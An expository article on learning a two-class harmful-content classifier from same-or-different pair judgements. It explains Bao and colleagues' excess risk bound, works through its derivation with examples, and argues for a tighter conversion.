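# Training a harmful-content classifier from same-or-different judgements, and the excess risk bound that applies

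## Harmful-content classifiers, absolute labels and same-or-different answers

A harmful-content classifier sorts text or images into two classes, harmful and benign, under a written policy. Developers usually train it on items that people have marked one at a time. In similarity-based classification, a branch of machine learning, annotators instead look at two items together and report only whether both belong to the same class. Han Bao and co-authors proved a limit on how far a classifier trained this way can fall short of the best possible one in *Pairwise Supervision Can Provably Elicit a Decision Boundary* (2022). The theorem covers two-class problems in general, and content moderation is one candidate application.

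### What the classifiers do and how they learn

Social media companies run such classifiers on posts and uploads. AI companies run them on the prompts people send to a language model and on the model's replies, where they are usually called guardrail models. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, covers several from Nvidia, Alibaba and other developers. A typical guardrail model checks a prompt or reply against a list of risk categories and returns "safe" or "unsafe". Other systems rank items for human review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude rates its own conversations after each reply, judging whether a request may violate the usage policy, what kind of harm it involves and what priority it should have for human review. Even a graded score leads to a yes-or-no decision, because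 somebody has to choose the score at which the system blocks an item or sends it to a reviewer.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional way to train a classifier. Staff collect thousands of examples and label each as safe or unsafe under a policy, and the classifier learns whatever distinguishes the two groups. The policy text is not an input, so the classifier learns the policy only from the labels, including any systematic mistakes in them.

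The model OpenAI released with that announcement takes both the policy and the content as input, so a developer can revise the policy without retraining. Labels still matter. OpenAI built the internal forerunner of this model by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts, and found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels could outperform the policy-reading model. Small classifiers also take less compute to run, and OpenAI uses them to select content for its slower model to examine.

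### Where absolute labels run short

An absolute label is a judgement that a single item is harmful or benign. Some absolute labels are expensive because only a specialist can give them. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, give the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a deduction from an asset's value to allow for risk. Hiding it can misrepresent what the asset is worth, but a reader who doesn't know the term sees nothing wrong with the request. Domain experts labelled the group's test set of 2,275 items from finance, medicine and law. For the training set, which is about 25 times as large, the group used three language models as labellers and kept an item only if at least two of them chose the same category. The group notes that hiring specialists on that scale takes a lot of resources.

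Labelling scientific hazards takes even longer. For *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific safety risks, three doctoral candidates from the matching field rated each sample, and the slowest step was checking its content against the literature and patent databases. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a smaller exercise in which four substance-use researchers labelled 600 online posts at $20 an hour. Their agreement was 0.46 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, and 145 of the posts had no majority for any label. The organisers considered expert labelling infeasible beyond a few hundred posts.

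Some content also harms the people who look at it. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 content moderators who worked for international contractors and studied a second group in the United States. In both samples, about 26% of moderators scored above the clinical cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder. Ongoing stress and avoidant coping predicted worse symptoms, and a poor workplace culture was associated with more severe depression, so the amount of disturbing material was not the whole explanation. According to *Locating Risk* (2025), annotators and red-teamers (people who deliberately attack a model to find its faults) also face secondary trauma and burnout.

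The law also makes it harder to get labels for images of child sexual abuse, because possessing such images is a crime in most countries. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that OpenAI trained its classifier for these images in partnership with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, using access-controlled data from past cases. A developer without such a partner cannot simply commission more labels.

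Plentiful labels may still be unreliable. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish several reasons why annotators label the same item differently. An annotator may misunderstand the task, for instance by judging a whole exchange when the instructions ask about the reply alone. The policy may be vague, as when a ban on "offensive language" doesn't specify whether a teacher may quote it in a lesson. Or the annotators may hold different values, in which case clearer wording can resolve the disagreement only by favouring one side. Most projects resolve disagreement by majority vote, which hides the cause. The disagreement can be large. Annotators who reviewed a safety dataset for *Paved with True Intents* (2026) disagreed with more than a quarter of its original labels.

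### Same, different, or worse

A pair answer is a judgement that two items are in the same class or in different classes. Suppose that a gardening forum bans personal insults, and take four posts:

- A: "You are a fool, and your roses look it."
- B: "Nobody here likes you. Go away."
- C: "I was a fool to prune my roses in August."
- D: "How much lime does clay soil need?"

An annotator should answer "same" for posts A and B, because both break the rule, and "different" for A and C, because only A does. Let Y and Y′ be the labels of the two posts in a pair, with +1 for harmful and −1 for benign. The pair answer is T = YY′, which is +1 when the labels match and −1 when they differ. Posts C and D also have T = +1, since neither breaks the rule, so we can't tell from "same" alone whether both posts are harmful or both are benign.

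In the technical literature, "similar" means only that two posts belong to the same class. Posts A and C share a topic and several words but belong to different classes, while C and D have little in common except that both are allowed. *XSTest* (2023), a test suite for language models that refuse too much, contains many pairs like A and C, such as a harmless question about how to kill a Python process (a running program) and one about how to kill a person. An annotator who answers by topic or wording will get such pairs wrong, so the phrasing of the same-or-different question matters a good deal.

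A comparison is a judgement of which of two items is more harmful. It is easy to confuse with a pair answer, which is a judgement of whether the two items have the same label.

| Judgement | Posts A and B | Posts A and C | Posts C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute labels | harmful, harmful | harmful, benign | benign, benign |
| Pair answer | same (T = +1) | different (T = −1) | same (T = +1) |
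| Comparison | debatable | A is more harmful | no clear answer |

Someone can rank A above C without knowing where the forum draws its line, but they need that line to put A and C in different classes. Evidence that people find comparisons easy is therefore not evidence that they find same-or-different questions easy. Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026), in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, argue for a numerical comparison called the "confidence difference", which measures how much more likely one item is than another to belong to the positive class. Their example is a doctor who struggles to give each of two patients an exact probability of disease but can more easily estimate the gap between them, which doesn't require deciding whether both are ill.

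### Why anyone would ask about pairs

Bao, Niu and Sugiyama wrote *Classification from Pairwise Similarity and Unlabeled Data* (2018) with opinion research in mind rather than moderation. People often hesitate to state their religion, their politics or their views on racial issues, so the three suggested that an indirect question might be easier to answer, such as "Which person do you have the same belief as?" A respondent who names somebody supplies a same-class pair without declaring the belief itself. Bao and his co-authors related this to randomised response, a survey technique that uses indirect questioning to avoid social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that look respectable. They also expected pairs to be cheaper to collect than full labels. Their method learned from same-class pairs and unlabelled items, whereas the 2022 theorem uses both "same" and "different" answers.

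The privacy motive for same-or-different answers applies less directly to moderation, because a survey respondent is protecting a fact about themselves, while an annotator is judging a stranger's post and usually has nothing to conceal. Pair answers also don't obviously ease the shortages of specialist time and of people willing to look at disturbing material, since each answer requires reading two items instead of one. They could more plausibly improve reliability, because an annotator who is unsure how a vague policy applies to a post may still recognise that two posts should get the same label. But the annotator could equally be unsure how to label each post, and uncertainty about both would then affect the pair answer.

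The mathematical analysis leaves out part of this difficulty by assuming that the two items are independent random draws from the same pool, and that the same-or-different answer T is the product of their labels, even if the annotator never decides on either label separately.

### Error, excess risk and what a bound promises

Suppose that 1,000 posts reach the gardening forum in a month and 110 of them are harmful. The base rate, π, is the share of items in a given pool or stream that are harmful; here it is 11%. Suppose also that a classifier can detect only whether a post contains an insulting word. Of the 100 posts that do, 80 are harmful and 20 are friendly teasing. The other 900 posts include 30 harmful ones.

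Pointwise error, R_point, is the share of items a classifier puts in the wrong class. *Pairwise Supervision* and textbook treatments such as *To Bayes or Not To Bayes?* (2018) define it equivalently as the probability of misclassifying an item drawn at random. A classifier that flags every post with an insulting word makes 20 + 30 = 50 mistakes on the forum, an error of 5%.

No other rule based on that single clue does better, so 5% is also the Bayes error, R*, which is the lowest pointwise error any classifier could reach from the same evidence. It is above zero because that evidence sometimes accompanies a harmful post and sometimes a benign one. A classifier that could read the full text would have a lower Bayes error, but some error would remain if people labelled identical posts differently.

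Excess risk is a classifier's error minus the lowest error possible. A shorter word list might correctly flag 40 harmful posts, miss the other 70, and wrongly flag 10 teasing ones. Its error would be 8% and its excess risk 3 percentage points. A program that flags nothing misses all 110 harmful posts, so its error equals the base rate, 11%, and its excess risk is 6 points.

Pointwise error gives a missed threat the same weight as a wrongly blocked joke. It also averages over everyone, so a single pooled figure can hide large differences between groups. Rodriguez and colleagues report that OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images correctly flagged about 61% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

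Training rarely minimises the number of mistakes directly. A classifier typically computes a score f(x) for an item x and labels the item harmful if the score is positive. Raising a harmful post's score from −0.4 to −0.3 is an improvement, but the post is still misclassified, so the number of mistakes doesn't change. As Wang and colleagues note, a loss that only counts errors is non-smooth and hard to optimise. Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth or convex function used in place of the error count. One example is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where y is the item's label. For the harmful post, it falls from 1.4 to 1.3 as the score improves, and it reaches zero once the score is 1 or more. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), and the squared loss are also surrogates. A surrogate is classification-calibrated if driving it to its minimum also drives the classification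 error to its minimum, as is true of the hinge and logistic losses.

A finite-sample bound links excess risk to the amount of training data. For a classifier trained on m pairs with same-or-different answers, the excess risk would be at most B with probability at least 1 − δ. B depends on m, δ, the surrogate loss and how flexible a family of classifiers the developer allows. The probability comes from the random choice of training pairs. If δ = 0.05 and many teams each drew m random pairs from the same pool and trained in the same way, at least 95% of them would, in the long run, have an excess risk no greater than B. A smaller δ gives more certainty but raises B, unless the team collects more pairs.

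A bound like this can be correct but too loose to be useful. If B were 0.04 for the gardening forum, the bound would guarantee an error of at most 9%, better than the 11% from flagging nothing. If B were 0.10, it would allow an error of up to 15%, which a program that never flagged a post would satisfy. For same-or-different answers, we therefore need to know whether such a bound exists and on what assumptions. We also need to know whether it would rule out anything that matters, given a realistic number of pairs, quality of answers and base rates for a safety classifier.

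## How same-or-different answers fix a decision boundary

The bound for same-or-different training starts from an equation relating a classifier's error on random pairs to its error on single items. *Pairwise Supervision Can Provably Elicit a Decision Boundary*, by Bao and his co-authors, proves that the pair error determines the single-item error, except for an ambiguity about which class is which.

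### From pair error to pointwise error

A classifier h assigns each item x a class h(x), either +1 or −1. The product h(x)h(x′) serves as its same-or-different prediction for a pair of items, since it is +1 when h puts both in the same class and −1 when it puts them in different classes. The pair error, R_pair, is the probability that this product differs from the pair answer T on a random pair.

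The gardening forum's insulting-word classifier passes post B ("Nobody here likes you. Go away"), which is harmful but contains no insulting word, and flags post C, the harmless remark about pruning roses, because it contains "fool". Both judgements are wrong, but the classifier still puts the posts in different classes, which is the right answer for the pair. With two classes, the pair answer is always right when both items are misjudged, so it is wrong only when the classifier misjudges exactly one of them.

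Write R for the pointwise error. If the two items are independent draws, the probabilities multiply:

| First item | Second item | Pair | Probability | At R = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | (1 − R)² | 0.81 |
| right | wrong | wrong | (1 − R)R | 0.09 |
| wrong | right | wrong | R(1 − R) | 0.09 |
| wrong | wrong | right | R² | 0.01 |

Adding the two middle rows gives

R_pair = 2R(1 − R),

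so a classifier with a pointwise error of 10% has a pair error of 18%. Going backwards means solving a quadratic equation for R:

R = ½ ± ½√(1 − 2R_pair).

With R_pair = 0.18 the square root is √0.64 = 0.8, and the solutions are 0.1 and 0.9. One belongs to the classifier and the other to the same classifier with its classes swapped, since swapping turns every right answer into a wrong one. The clustering error, R_clus, is the smaller of the two:

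R_clus = ½ − ½√(1 − 2R_pair).

R_clus falls whenever R_pair falls, so the classifier with the lowest pair error is also the one that best separates the classes, whatever the base rate. But the same improvement in pointwise error reduces pair error much less when a classifier is close to guessing. Lowering pointwise error from 10% to 5% lowers pair error from 18% to 9.5%, while lowering it from 45% to 40% lowers pair error only from 49.5% to 48%. This is why the finite-sample bound contains a square root.

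### Where the identity can fail

The derivation multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the items in a pair are independent. Suppose a team pairs each post with a near copy, and the classifier treats copies alike. If its pointwise error is 10%, it gets both posts right in 90% of pairs and both wrong in the other 10%. It never gets exactly one wrong, so its pair error is zero.

The derivation also takes T to be YY′, the product of the two true labels. The theorem allows the true label of a given text to vary at random. Suppose 80% of annotators would call each of two posts harmful, and the two labels vary independently. The pair answer is then "same" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and "different" with probability 0.32. Bao's team expected this flexibility to help with annotation noise.

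The equation holds only if the noise in the two labels is independent. An annotator may be strict or lenient on every post, which makes the two labels correlated. If half of all annotators would flag both of two borderline posts and the other half would flag neither, everyone answers "same", whereas independent labels would produce "different" half the time. The equation also fails if annotators compare the posts by topic, because the answer T is then no longer the product of any two labels.

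### Telling the harmful side from the benign side

Reversing every label leaves every pair answer unchanged, because (−Y)(−Y′) = YY′. Someone could therefore sort the forum's posts into two groups that agree with every pair answer and still not know which group the moderators should delete. Deciding which group is which, called class assignment, requires information from outside the pairs.

A few absolute labels are enough to decide which class is the harmful one. The developer has some randomly drawn items labelled, then keeps or swaps the classes, whichever makes fewer mistakes on those items. If the classifier has a 10% error rate, five labelled items lead to the wrong choice only when it misjudges at least three of them, which has a probability of about 0.9%. This works at any base rate. It also needs far fewer labels than earlier two-step methods, which learned a similarity measure from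 pairs and then used it to train a new classifier.

The alternative needs no absolute labels, but we must know which class is the majority. On the gardening forum most posts are benign, so a post in a random pair usually has a benign partner. When it does, the answer is "different" (T = −1) if the post is harmful and "same" (T = +1) if it is benign. T is then the opposite of the post's own label, which is +1 for harmful and −1 for benign. So if we compare the classifier's output for each single post with T, a classifier that hasn't swapped the two classes should disagree with T most of the time.

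Q(h) is that rate of disagreement, averaged over both items in a pair:

Q(h) = E[ ½·1{h(X) ≠ T} + ½·1{h(X′) ≠ T} ],

where E is the average over random pairs and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. To calculate it, split the pairs by the partner's class. With probability π the partner is harmful, T equals the item's own label, and the classifier disagrees with T when it misjudges the item, which happens at rate R. With probability 1 − π the partner is benign, T is the opposite of the label, and the classifier disagrees with T when it judges the item correctly. Hence

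Q = πR + (1 − π)(1 − R), or equivalently Q − ½ = (2π − 1)(R − ½).

At a base rate of 5%, a classifier with a 10% error has Q = 0.86, and its swapped twin has Q = 0.14. The rule for choosing between them is

s = sign(2π − 1) · sign(1 − 2Q),

where s = +1 means keep the classes and s = −1 means swap them. For Q = 0.86 both factors are negative, so their product is positive and the classifier stays as it is. The rule uses only the sign of 2π − 1, so the developer needn't know the base rate exactly. But the pair answers can't supply that sign. They come out "same" with probability π² + (1 − π)², which is 90.5% whether 5% or 95% of the items are harmful.

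In practice the developer estimates Q from m pairs, and the rule fails if the estimate lands on the wrong side of ½. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expected value, caps the probability of this at exp(−2m(Q − ½)²). Substituting the formula for Q − ½ turns the cap into

exp(−(m/2)(2π − 1)²(2R − 1)²).

For a classifier with R = 0.1, the number of pairs that brings this down to 1% depends heavily on the base rate:

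| Base rate π | Q with classes the right way round | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 18 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 58 |
| 0.40 | 0.58 | 360 |
| 0.45 | 0.54 | 1,440 |
| 0.49 | 0.508 | about 36,000 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | no number is enough |

When the classes are equally common, Q is ½ for every classifier and for the same classifier with its labels swapped, so only outside labels can show which of the two to use. This choice is easy when harmful content is rare, and eighteen pairs are enough to make it. The boundary between the classes can still be poor, however. At a base rate of 5%, a classifier with a 10% error rate makes twice as many mistakes as a program that flags nothing.

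If two posts belong to different classes, a judgement of which is more harmful would normally identify the harmful one. *Binary Classification from Coupled Pairwise Labels* (Tate, Sugiyama and Uchida, 2026) uses both a same-or-different judgement and a comparison on each pair to build a single training objective. Its formula divides by the difference between the two class shares, so it still requires one class to be more common than the other.

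### Why counting the flagged items isn't enough

Even when most posts are benign, running the classifier on unlabelled posts and calling the larger group benign can swap the classes. Suppose an argument breaks out on the forum and 400 of the next 1,000 posts are harmful. A classifier flags all 400, plus 200 benign ones. Its error is 20%, but it has flagged 600 posts, so calling the larger group benign would swap the classes and raise the error to 80%. For the same classifier, Q is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the rule correctly keeps the classes as they are.

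Counting more posts wouldn't help, because 60% is the true share of posts that the classifier flags. Bao and his co-authors show that such failures are possible at any base rate, but only with a fairly weak classifier. By the same arithmetic, the shortcut can go wrong only if the clustering error exceeds the distance between the base rate and one half. That threshold is 10% on the quarrelsome forum and 45% where one post in twenty is harmful, so the shortcut is riskiest when the classes are nearly balanced.

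### The two-stage algorithm

The identity and the sign rule together give a way to train a classifier from pair answers alone. Bao's team called it CIPS, for "classifier with inner product similarity". An inner product is a way of multiplying two vectors, and since each item here has a single score, it reduces to ordinary multiplication. The algorithm has these steps:

1. Divide the pairs at random into two sets.
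2. On the first set, find the score function f that minimises the average surrogate loss of the product f(x)f(x′) against the pair answer T.
3. On the second set, estimate Q for the classifier sign(f(x)), and use the rule to decide whether to swap its classes.

Suppose that f gives one post a score of 2 and another a score of −1.5. Their product is −3, which is a confident prediction of "different". If the annotator also answered "different", the hinge loss is zero. If the annotator answered "same", the loss is 1 + 3 = 4, and training will push the two scores towards the same side of the boundary. Calculating the loss doesn't require knowing whether either post is harmful.

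The third step needs fresh pairs because the developer has already chosen f to suit the first set, and reusing those pairs would make the errors of the two stages depend on each other. The second set can be much smaller as long as the classes are clearly unequal in size. If the aim is only to sort items into two unnamed groups, all the pairs can go into training. A variant adds unlabelled pairs. If the base rate is known, it can train on "same" answers and unlabelled pairs alone, much as the 2018 method did.

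The theorem applies to the f that minimises the average loss, but training may not find it. The loss is generally non-convex, so gradient descent, the usual method of improving f in small steps, may stop at a worse f. The non-convexity comes from the symmetry between f and −f, which have the same loss on every pair. If the loss were convex, the midpoint of f and −f would have a loss no higher than theirs. But that midpoint scores every item zero, which separates nothing, and any useful f has a lower loss.

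Image experiments show that the starting point and the choice of loss can determine whether training on pairs works at all. In *Multi-class Classification without Multi-class Labels*, Hsu, Lv and colleagues (2019) tested two losses for pairs, neither of them the one in CIPS, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With an older loss, a 16-layer network ended with an error of 81.1% from a random start, but 10.3% when the group first trained it on 4,000 ordinary labels. With their own loss, the error was 8.3% from a random start.

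One version of CIPS has an exact solution. Let f(x) = w·x, a weighted sum of the item's features, and fix the length of the weight vector w at 1. Use the unhinged loss, 1 − T·f(x)f(x′), which is the hinge loss without its floor at zero. Without the fixed length, it could fall for ever as the weights grew. The average loss over m pairs is then 1 − wᵀMw, where

M = (1/2m) Σ T(xx′ᵀ + x′xᵀ).

Each pair contributes a term to M, made up of the products of every feature of one item with every feature of the other. M adds the terms from "same" pairs and subtracts those from "different" pairs. An eigenvector of M is a direction that M stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. The best w is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Standard software finds it directly, with no risk of stopping at a poor solution.

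Since T = YY′ and the items are independent, M approaches μμᵀ as the pairs accumulate, where μ is the average of Y·X, the feature vectors with the signs of the benign ones flipped. The top eigenvector of M therefore approaches the direction of μ or −μ. Training on absolute labels with the same loss would also lead to μ, so in the limit the pairs lose only the sign. But an exact solution may still be a poor classifier. When harmful items are rare, the benign ones dominate μ unless the developer first subtracts the average from each feature, and without a constant term in f the boundary has to pass through the origin.

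### What came before

Before CIPS, Zhang and Yan (2007) recovered a boundary from pairs and avoided the non-convexity in *On the Value of Pairwise Constraints in Classification and Consistency*. For a linear score, the product (w·x)(w·x′) is a sum of terms wᵢwⱼxᵢx′ⱼ, so it is quadratic in the weights but linear in their products wᵢwⱼ. According to *Semi-Supervised Discriminatively Regularized Classifier with Pairwise Constraints* (Huang, Xue and Zhai, 2012), Zhang and Yan combined each pair into a single item made of feature products, then fitted the pair answers by regularised least squares, which is a convex problem.

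A final step converts the fitted coefficients into a boundary for single items. In their own variant of the method, Huang and colleagues arrange the coefficients in a symmetric matrix, take its top eigenvector, and set the sign with a few labelled items (one from each class in their experiments). The drawback is the number of coefficients, which is 125,250 for items with 500 features, whereas CIPS with a linear score has 500 weights and a constant.

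Zhang and Yan proved that their estimate is "sign-insensitive consistent", meaning that it converges to the best linear boundary as the number of pairs grows, except that the sign remains unknown. They had identified this ambiguity, and the need for class assignment, 15 years before CIPS. Their result covers only the limit, so it doesn't guarantee how close the boundary is after a finite number of pairs, such as 10,000. The 2022 theorem added that guarantee.

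Hsu and colleagues instead used a network that outputs a probability for each class. To get the predicted chance that two items match, they multiply the two items' probabilities for each class and add the products. If the network gives one post a 90% chance of being harmful and another 80%, it predicts "same" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Training raises the likelihood of the observed pair answers.

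CIPS with the logistic loss treats the same posts differently. If the scores are the log-odds of 90% and 80%, about 2.2 and 1.4, their product corresponds to a 95% chance of "same". The correct figure for independent labels is 74%, so the older model describes pair answers more accurately. But *Pairwise Supervision* provides a bound on the excess risk and a free choice of loss function, including losses such as the hinge loss that don't estimate probabilities. On benchmarks with enough pairs, the two methods perform about equally well.

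### More than two classes

With three classes, two mistakes no longer always cancel. Suppose two posts are both threats, and a classifier calls one spam and the other an insult. Its answer for the pair is then "different", when the correct answer is "same". The pair error therefore doesn't depend on the pointwise error alone, so the identity fails.

Training can still work, as Hsu and colleagues showed with a method designed for many classes. On CIFAR-10, its error was within one percentage point of the error from ordinary labels for each of the eight networks they tested. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, its error was 36.1%, compared with 35.4% from ordinary labels. The conditions were favourable because they derived the pair answers from correct class labels and used every pair in each training batch, so a batch of 100 images supplied 4,950 answers. They also needed some labelled images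 to find out which output stood for which class. *Multi-Class Classification from Noisy-Similarity-Labeled Data* (2020) covers the harder case in which some pair answers are wrong.

The theory for many classes is weaker. In *Learning from Aggregate Observations*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied likelihood methods of this kind and showed that pair answers can identify a classifier at most up to a reordering of the classes. Ten classes have 3,628,800 possible orders, while two classes have only two. Sometimes pair answers don't identify the classifier even up to a reordering.

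If a three-class model never gives any class a probability above 2/3, replacing every probability p with 2/3 − p produces a second model that predicts the same chance of "same" for every pair. The new probabilities still add up to 1, but an item with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 now has 0.17, 0.37 and 0.47, so its least likely class has become its most likely. No number of pair answers could distinguish the two models. With two classes, the equivalent step replaces p with 1 − p, which only swaps the classes. Zhang and colleagues found that their method worked well in experiments when the true labels were not too ambiguous. This is consistent with the calculation, because a confident model gives some classes probabilities above 2/3, which the replacement would turn negative.

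Bao and his co-authors suggest a one-versus-rest approach for CIPS, which trains a separate two-class classifier to distinguish each class from all the others. They have no theory for the combined result, so the theorem can cover a classifier that only separates harmful items from benign ones, but not a guardrail model's choice among a dozen risk categories. The approach also changes what annotators must answer. A threat and a piece of spam belong to different classes, but for a classifier that separates insults from everything else, the right answer is "same". A plain "different" doesn't show whether one of the items is an insult, so annotators may have to answer a separate question for every class.

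## The excess risk bound and how fast it shrinks

The equation R_pair = 2R(1 − R) relates two true error rates that a developer cannot observe directly. Training shows only how well a classifier fits a finite set of pairs. Theorem 3 of *Pairwise Supervision Can Provably Elicit a Decision Boundary* bounds how far the trained classifier's error can exceed the Bayes error, given the number of pairs, the surrogate loss and the family of score functions.

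### The theorem and its terms

Suppose the developer trains on m₁ pairs and keeps another m₂ for class assignment. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

excess risk ≤ √( ½ ψ⁻¹( A + 4Lκ + C√(2 log(2/(δ − r)) / m₁) ) ),

where

r = exp(−(m₂/2)(2π − 1)²(2R − 1)²).

The symbols have these meanings:

- A is the approximation error: the average surrogate loss of the best score function in the developer's family, minus the lowest average loss possible. Collecting more pairs doesn't reduce it.
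- κ is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of the family's flexibility. To compute it, replace the pair answers with coin flips, find the score function whose products f(x)f(x′) match the flips best, and average that match over many repetitions. L is the steepest slope of the loss, which is 1 for the hinge and logistic losses.
- The last term inside the brackets allows for an unlucky draw of training pairs. C is the largest loss that any pair could have.
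- ψ⁻¹ converts excess surrogate loss into excess pair error.
- r is the Hoeffding limit on the chance of choosing the wrong class assignment, and R is the pointwise error of the classifier before that step.

The theorem requires independent items, pair answers equal to the product of the two labels, a classification-calibrated loss with a limited slope, and scores that stay within fixed limits. The base rate can't be exactly one half, and δ must be larger than r.

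For a linear score f(x) = w·x, if the length of w times the length of the longest feature vector is at most B, then every score lies between −B and B, and κ is at most B²/√m₁. A hundred times as many pairs therefore makes this bound ten times smaller. Useful bounds are harder to get for large networks. *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (Nong and Ledent, 2026) uses a parameter-counting estimate that grows with the square root of the product of the number of weights and the number of layers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a ten-layer network with a million weights would have a complexity term of about √(10,000,000/100,000) = 10 after 100,000 pairs. Pair error never exceeds one half, so a bound of 10 on it is uninformative.

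### From surrogate loss to pair error

The proof begins by converting excess loss into excess error. For classifiers trained on absolute labels, the standard inequality is

ψ(excess error) ≤ excess surrogate loss,

which *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) credits to work by Bartlett and colleagues and by Zhang in the 2000s. The function ψ depends only on the choice of loss.

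Bao and his co-authors proved that the same ψ works for pairs. For two given items, let q be the probability that the pair answer is "same". The expected loss depends on the items' scores only through their product z = f(x)f(x′), and on their label probabilities only through q. The pair therefore behaves like a single item with label T and score z, so the older argument applies.

To find ψ(u), suppose that q = (1 + u)/2. Predicting "different" would then raise the error on this pair by u. We compare the lowest expected loss with the lowest that a score on the wrong side of zero can achieve. For the three usual losses, the best wrong-side score is zero itself:

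- The hinge loss has an expected value of 1 at z = 0 and 1 − u at its minimum, z = 1. Hence ψ(u) = u.
- The squared loss falls from 1 at z = 0 to 1 − u² at z = u. Hence ψ(u) = u².
- The logistic loss falls by at least u²/2, so ψ(u) is at least u²/2.

At zero, each of these expected losses slopes downwards at a rate proportional to u. The hinge loss keeps the same slope until z = 1. A smooth loss levels off after a distance roughly proportional to u, so its total drop is about u². The bound uses the inverse of ψ, so an excess loss of 0.03 limits the excess pair error to 3% for the hinge loss, but only to 17% for the squared loss and 24% for the logistic loss.

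Square roots of this kind are common for smooth losses. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (2024) derives a square-root bound on the distance between estimated and true class probabilities, and *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) studies how error bounds grow for smooth losses in general.

### From the training pairs to the finished classifier

The learned score function fits the training pairs at least as well as any other in the family. Its true average loss may still be higher than that of the best function in the family, because a random sample can understate the learned function's loss and overstate the best function's. With high probability, each of these errors is at most 2Lκ + C√(log(2/δ)/(2m₁)). Doubling this gives the second and third terms inside the brackets of the theorem, and adding A gives a limit on the total excess loss.

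Applying ψ⁻¹ turns that total into a limit on E, the excess pair error. The next step takes E to clustering error. Write a = 1 − 2R_pair for the trained classifier and b for the same quantity at the lowest possible pair error, so that b − a = 2E. By the identity, the excess clustering error is ½(√b − √a). The proof then uses the inequality

√b − √a ≤ √(b − a),

and so gets an excess clustering error of at most √(E/2).

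If the second stage picks the right class assignment, excess pointwise error equals excess clustering error. In the proof, the first stage fails with probability at most δ − r and the second with probability at most r, so by a union bound the chance that either fails is at most δ.

The second stage usually has little effect on the result, but it can remove the guarantee when the classes are nearly balanced. For example, with a base rate of 45%, a first-stage error of 10%, δ = 0.05 and m₂ = 1,000, r is about 0.041. This leaves 0.009 for the first stage and makes the confidence term about a fifth larger. If m₂ is 900 instead, r is 0.056, which is more than δ, so the theorem no longer applies.

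This is somewhat circular, since r depends on R, which the developer doesn't know. But the first stage limits the clustering error without using r. If that limit is, say, 12%, then (2R − 1)² is at least 0.58, and the developer can put this value into the formula for r.

### The published rates

If κ shrinks like 1/√m and the approximation error is zero, the terms inside the brackets shrink like m^(−1/2). With the hinge loss, the outer square root turns this into m^(−1/4). With the logistic loss, ψ⁻¹ adds another square root, so the rate becomes m^(−1/8). *Pairwise Supervision* gives both rates.

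These rates are slow. Halving a bound that shrinks like m^(−1/4) takes 16 times as many pairs, and halving one that shrinks like m^(−1/8) takes 256 times as many. For a classifier trained on absolute labels with the hinge loss, the usual rate is m^(−1/2), so halving the bound takes only four times as many labels.

Bao's team compared their result with earlier work on bipartite ranking, the task of placing positive items above negative ones. Converting a ranking guarantee into a classification guarantee involves a similar square root, and they described theirs as "a cost arising from problem reduction". They also listed a rate of m^(−1/2) for a rival method by Shimada and colleagues that estimates the ordinary error from pairs, and acknowledged that the first stage of CIPS converges more slowly.

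### A tighter conversion from the same identity

The bound shrinks this slowly largely because it relies on the inequality √b − √a ≤ √(b − a), which is very loose when a and b are both far from zero. For b = 1 and a = 0.94, the left side is 0.030 and the right side is 0.245.

The identity gives a better conversion with a little algebra. Let R now stand for the clustering error of the trained classifier. Its excess pair error is

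E = 2R(1 − R) − 2R*(1 − R*) = 2(R − R*)(1 − R − R*).

A clustering error is never above one half, so the last factor is at least ½ − R*. Dividing by it gives

R − R* ≤ E / (1 − 2R*).

The bound no longer contains the square root, so with the hinge loss the excess clustering error shrinks like m^(−1/2), as it does with absolute labels, unless the Bayes error is close to one half.

We can also solve the equation exactly:

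R − R* = ½ [ (1 − 2R*) − √((1 − 2R*)² − 2E) ].

When E is small, this is about half of the simpler linear limit, E/(1 − 2R*). The linear limit is never worse than the published one, √(E/2). No classifier has a pair error above one half, so E can't exceed (1 − 2R*)²/2, and in that range E/(1 − 2R*) is at most √(E/2).

| Loss | ψ(u) | Published conversion | Linear conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | u | m^(−1/4) | m^(−1/2) |
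| Squared | u² | m^(−1/8) | m^(−1/4) |
| Logistic | at least u²/2 | m^(−1/8) | m^(−1/4) |

The last column also matches what the same ψ would give for absolute labels. Learning from pairs therefore needn't have a slower rate, although the constant in front of it grows as the Bayes error rises.

*Pairwise Supervision* doesn't take this step. Waida and Kanamori (2025) don't either when they restate the identity and compare the theorem with their own results in *Statistical learnability of smooth boundaries via pairwise binary classification with deep ReLU networks*. The refinement needs no new assumption, and readers can check it from the two displayed lines of algebra.

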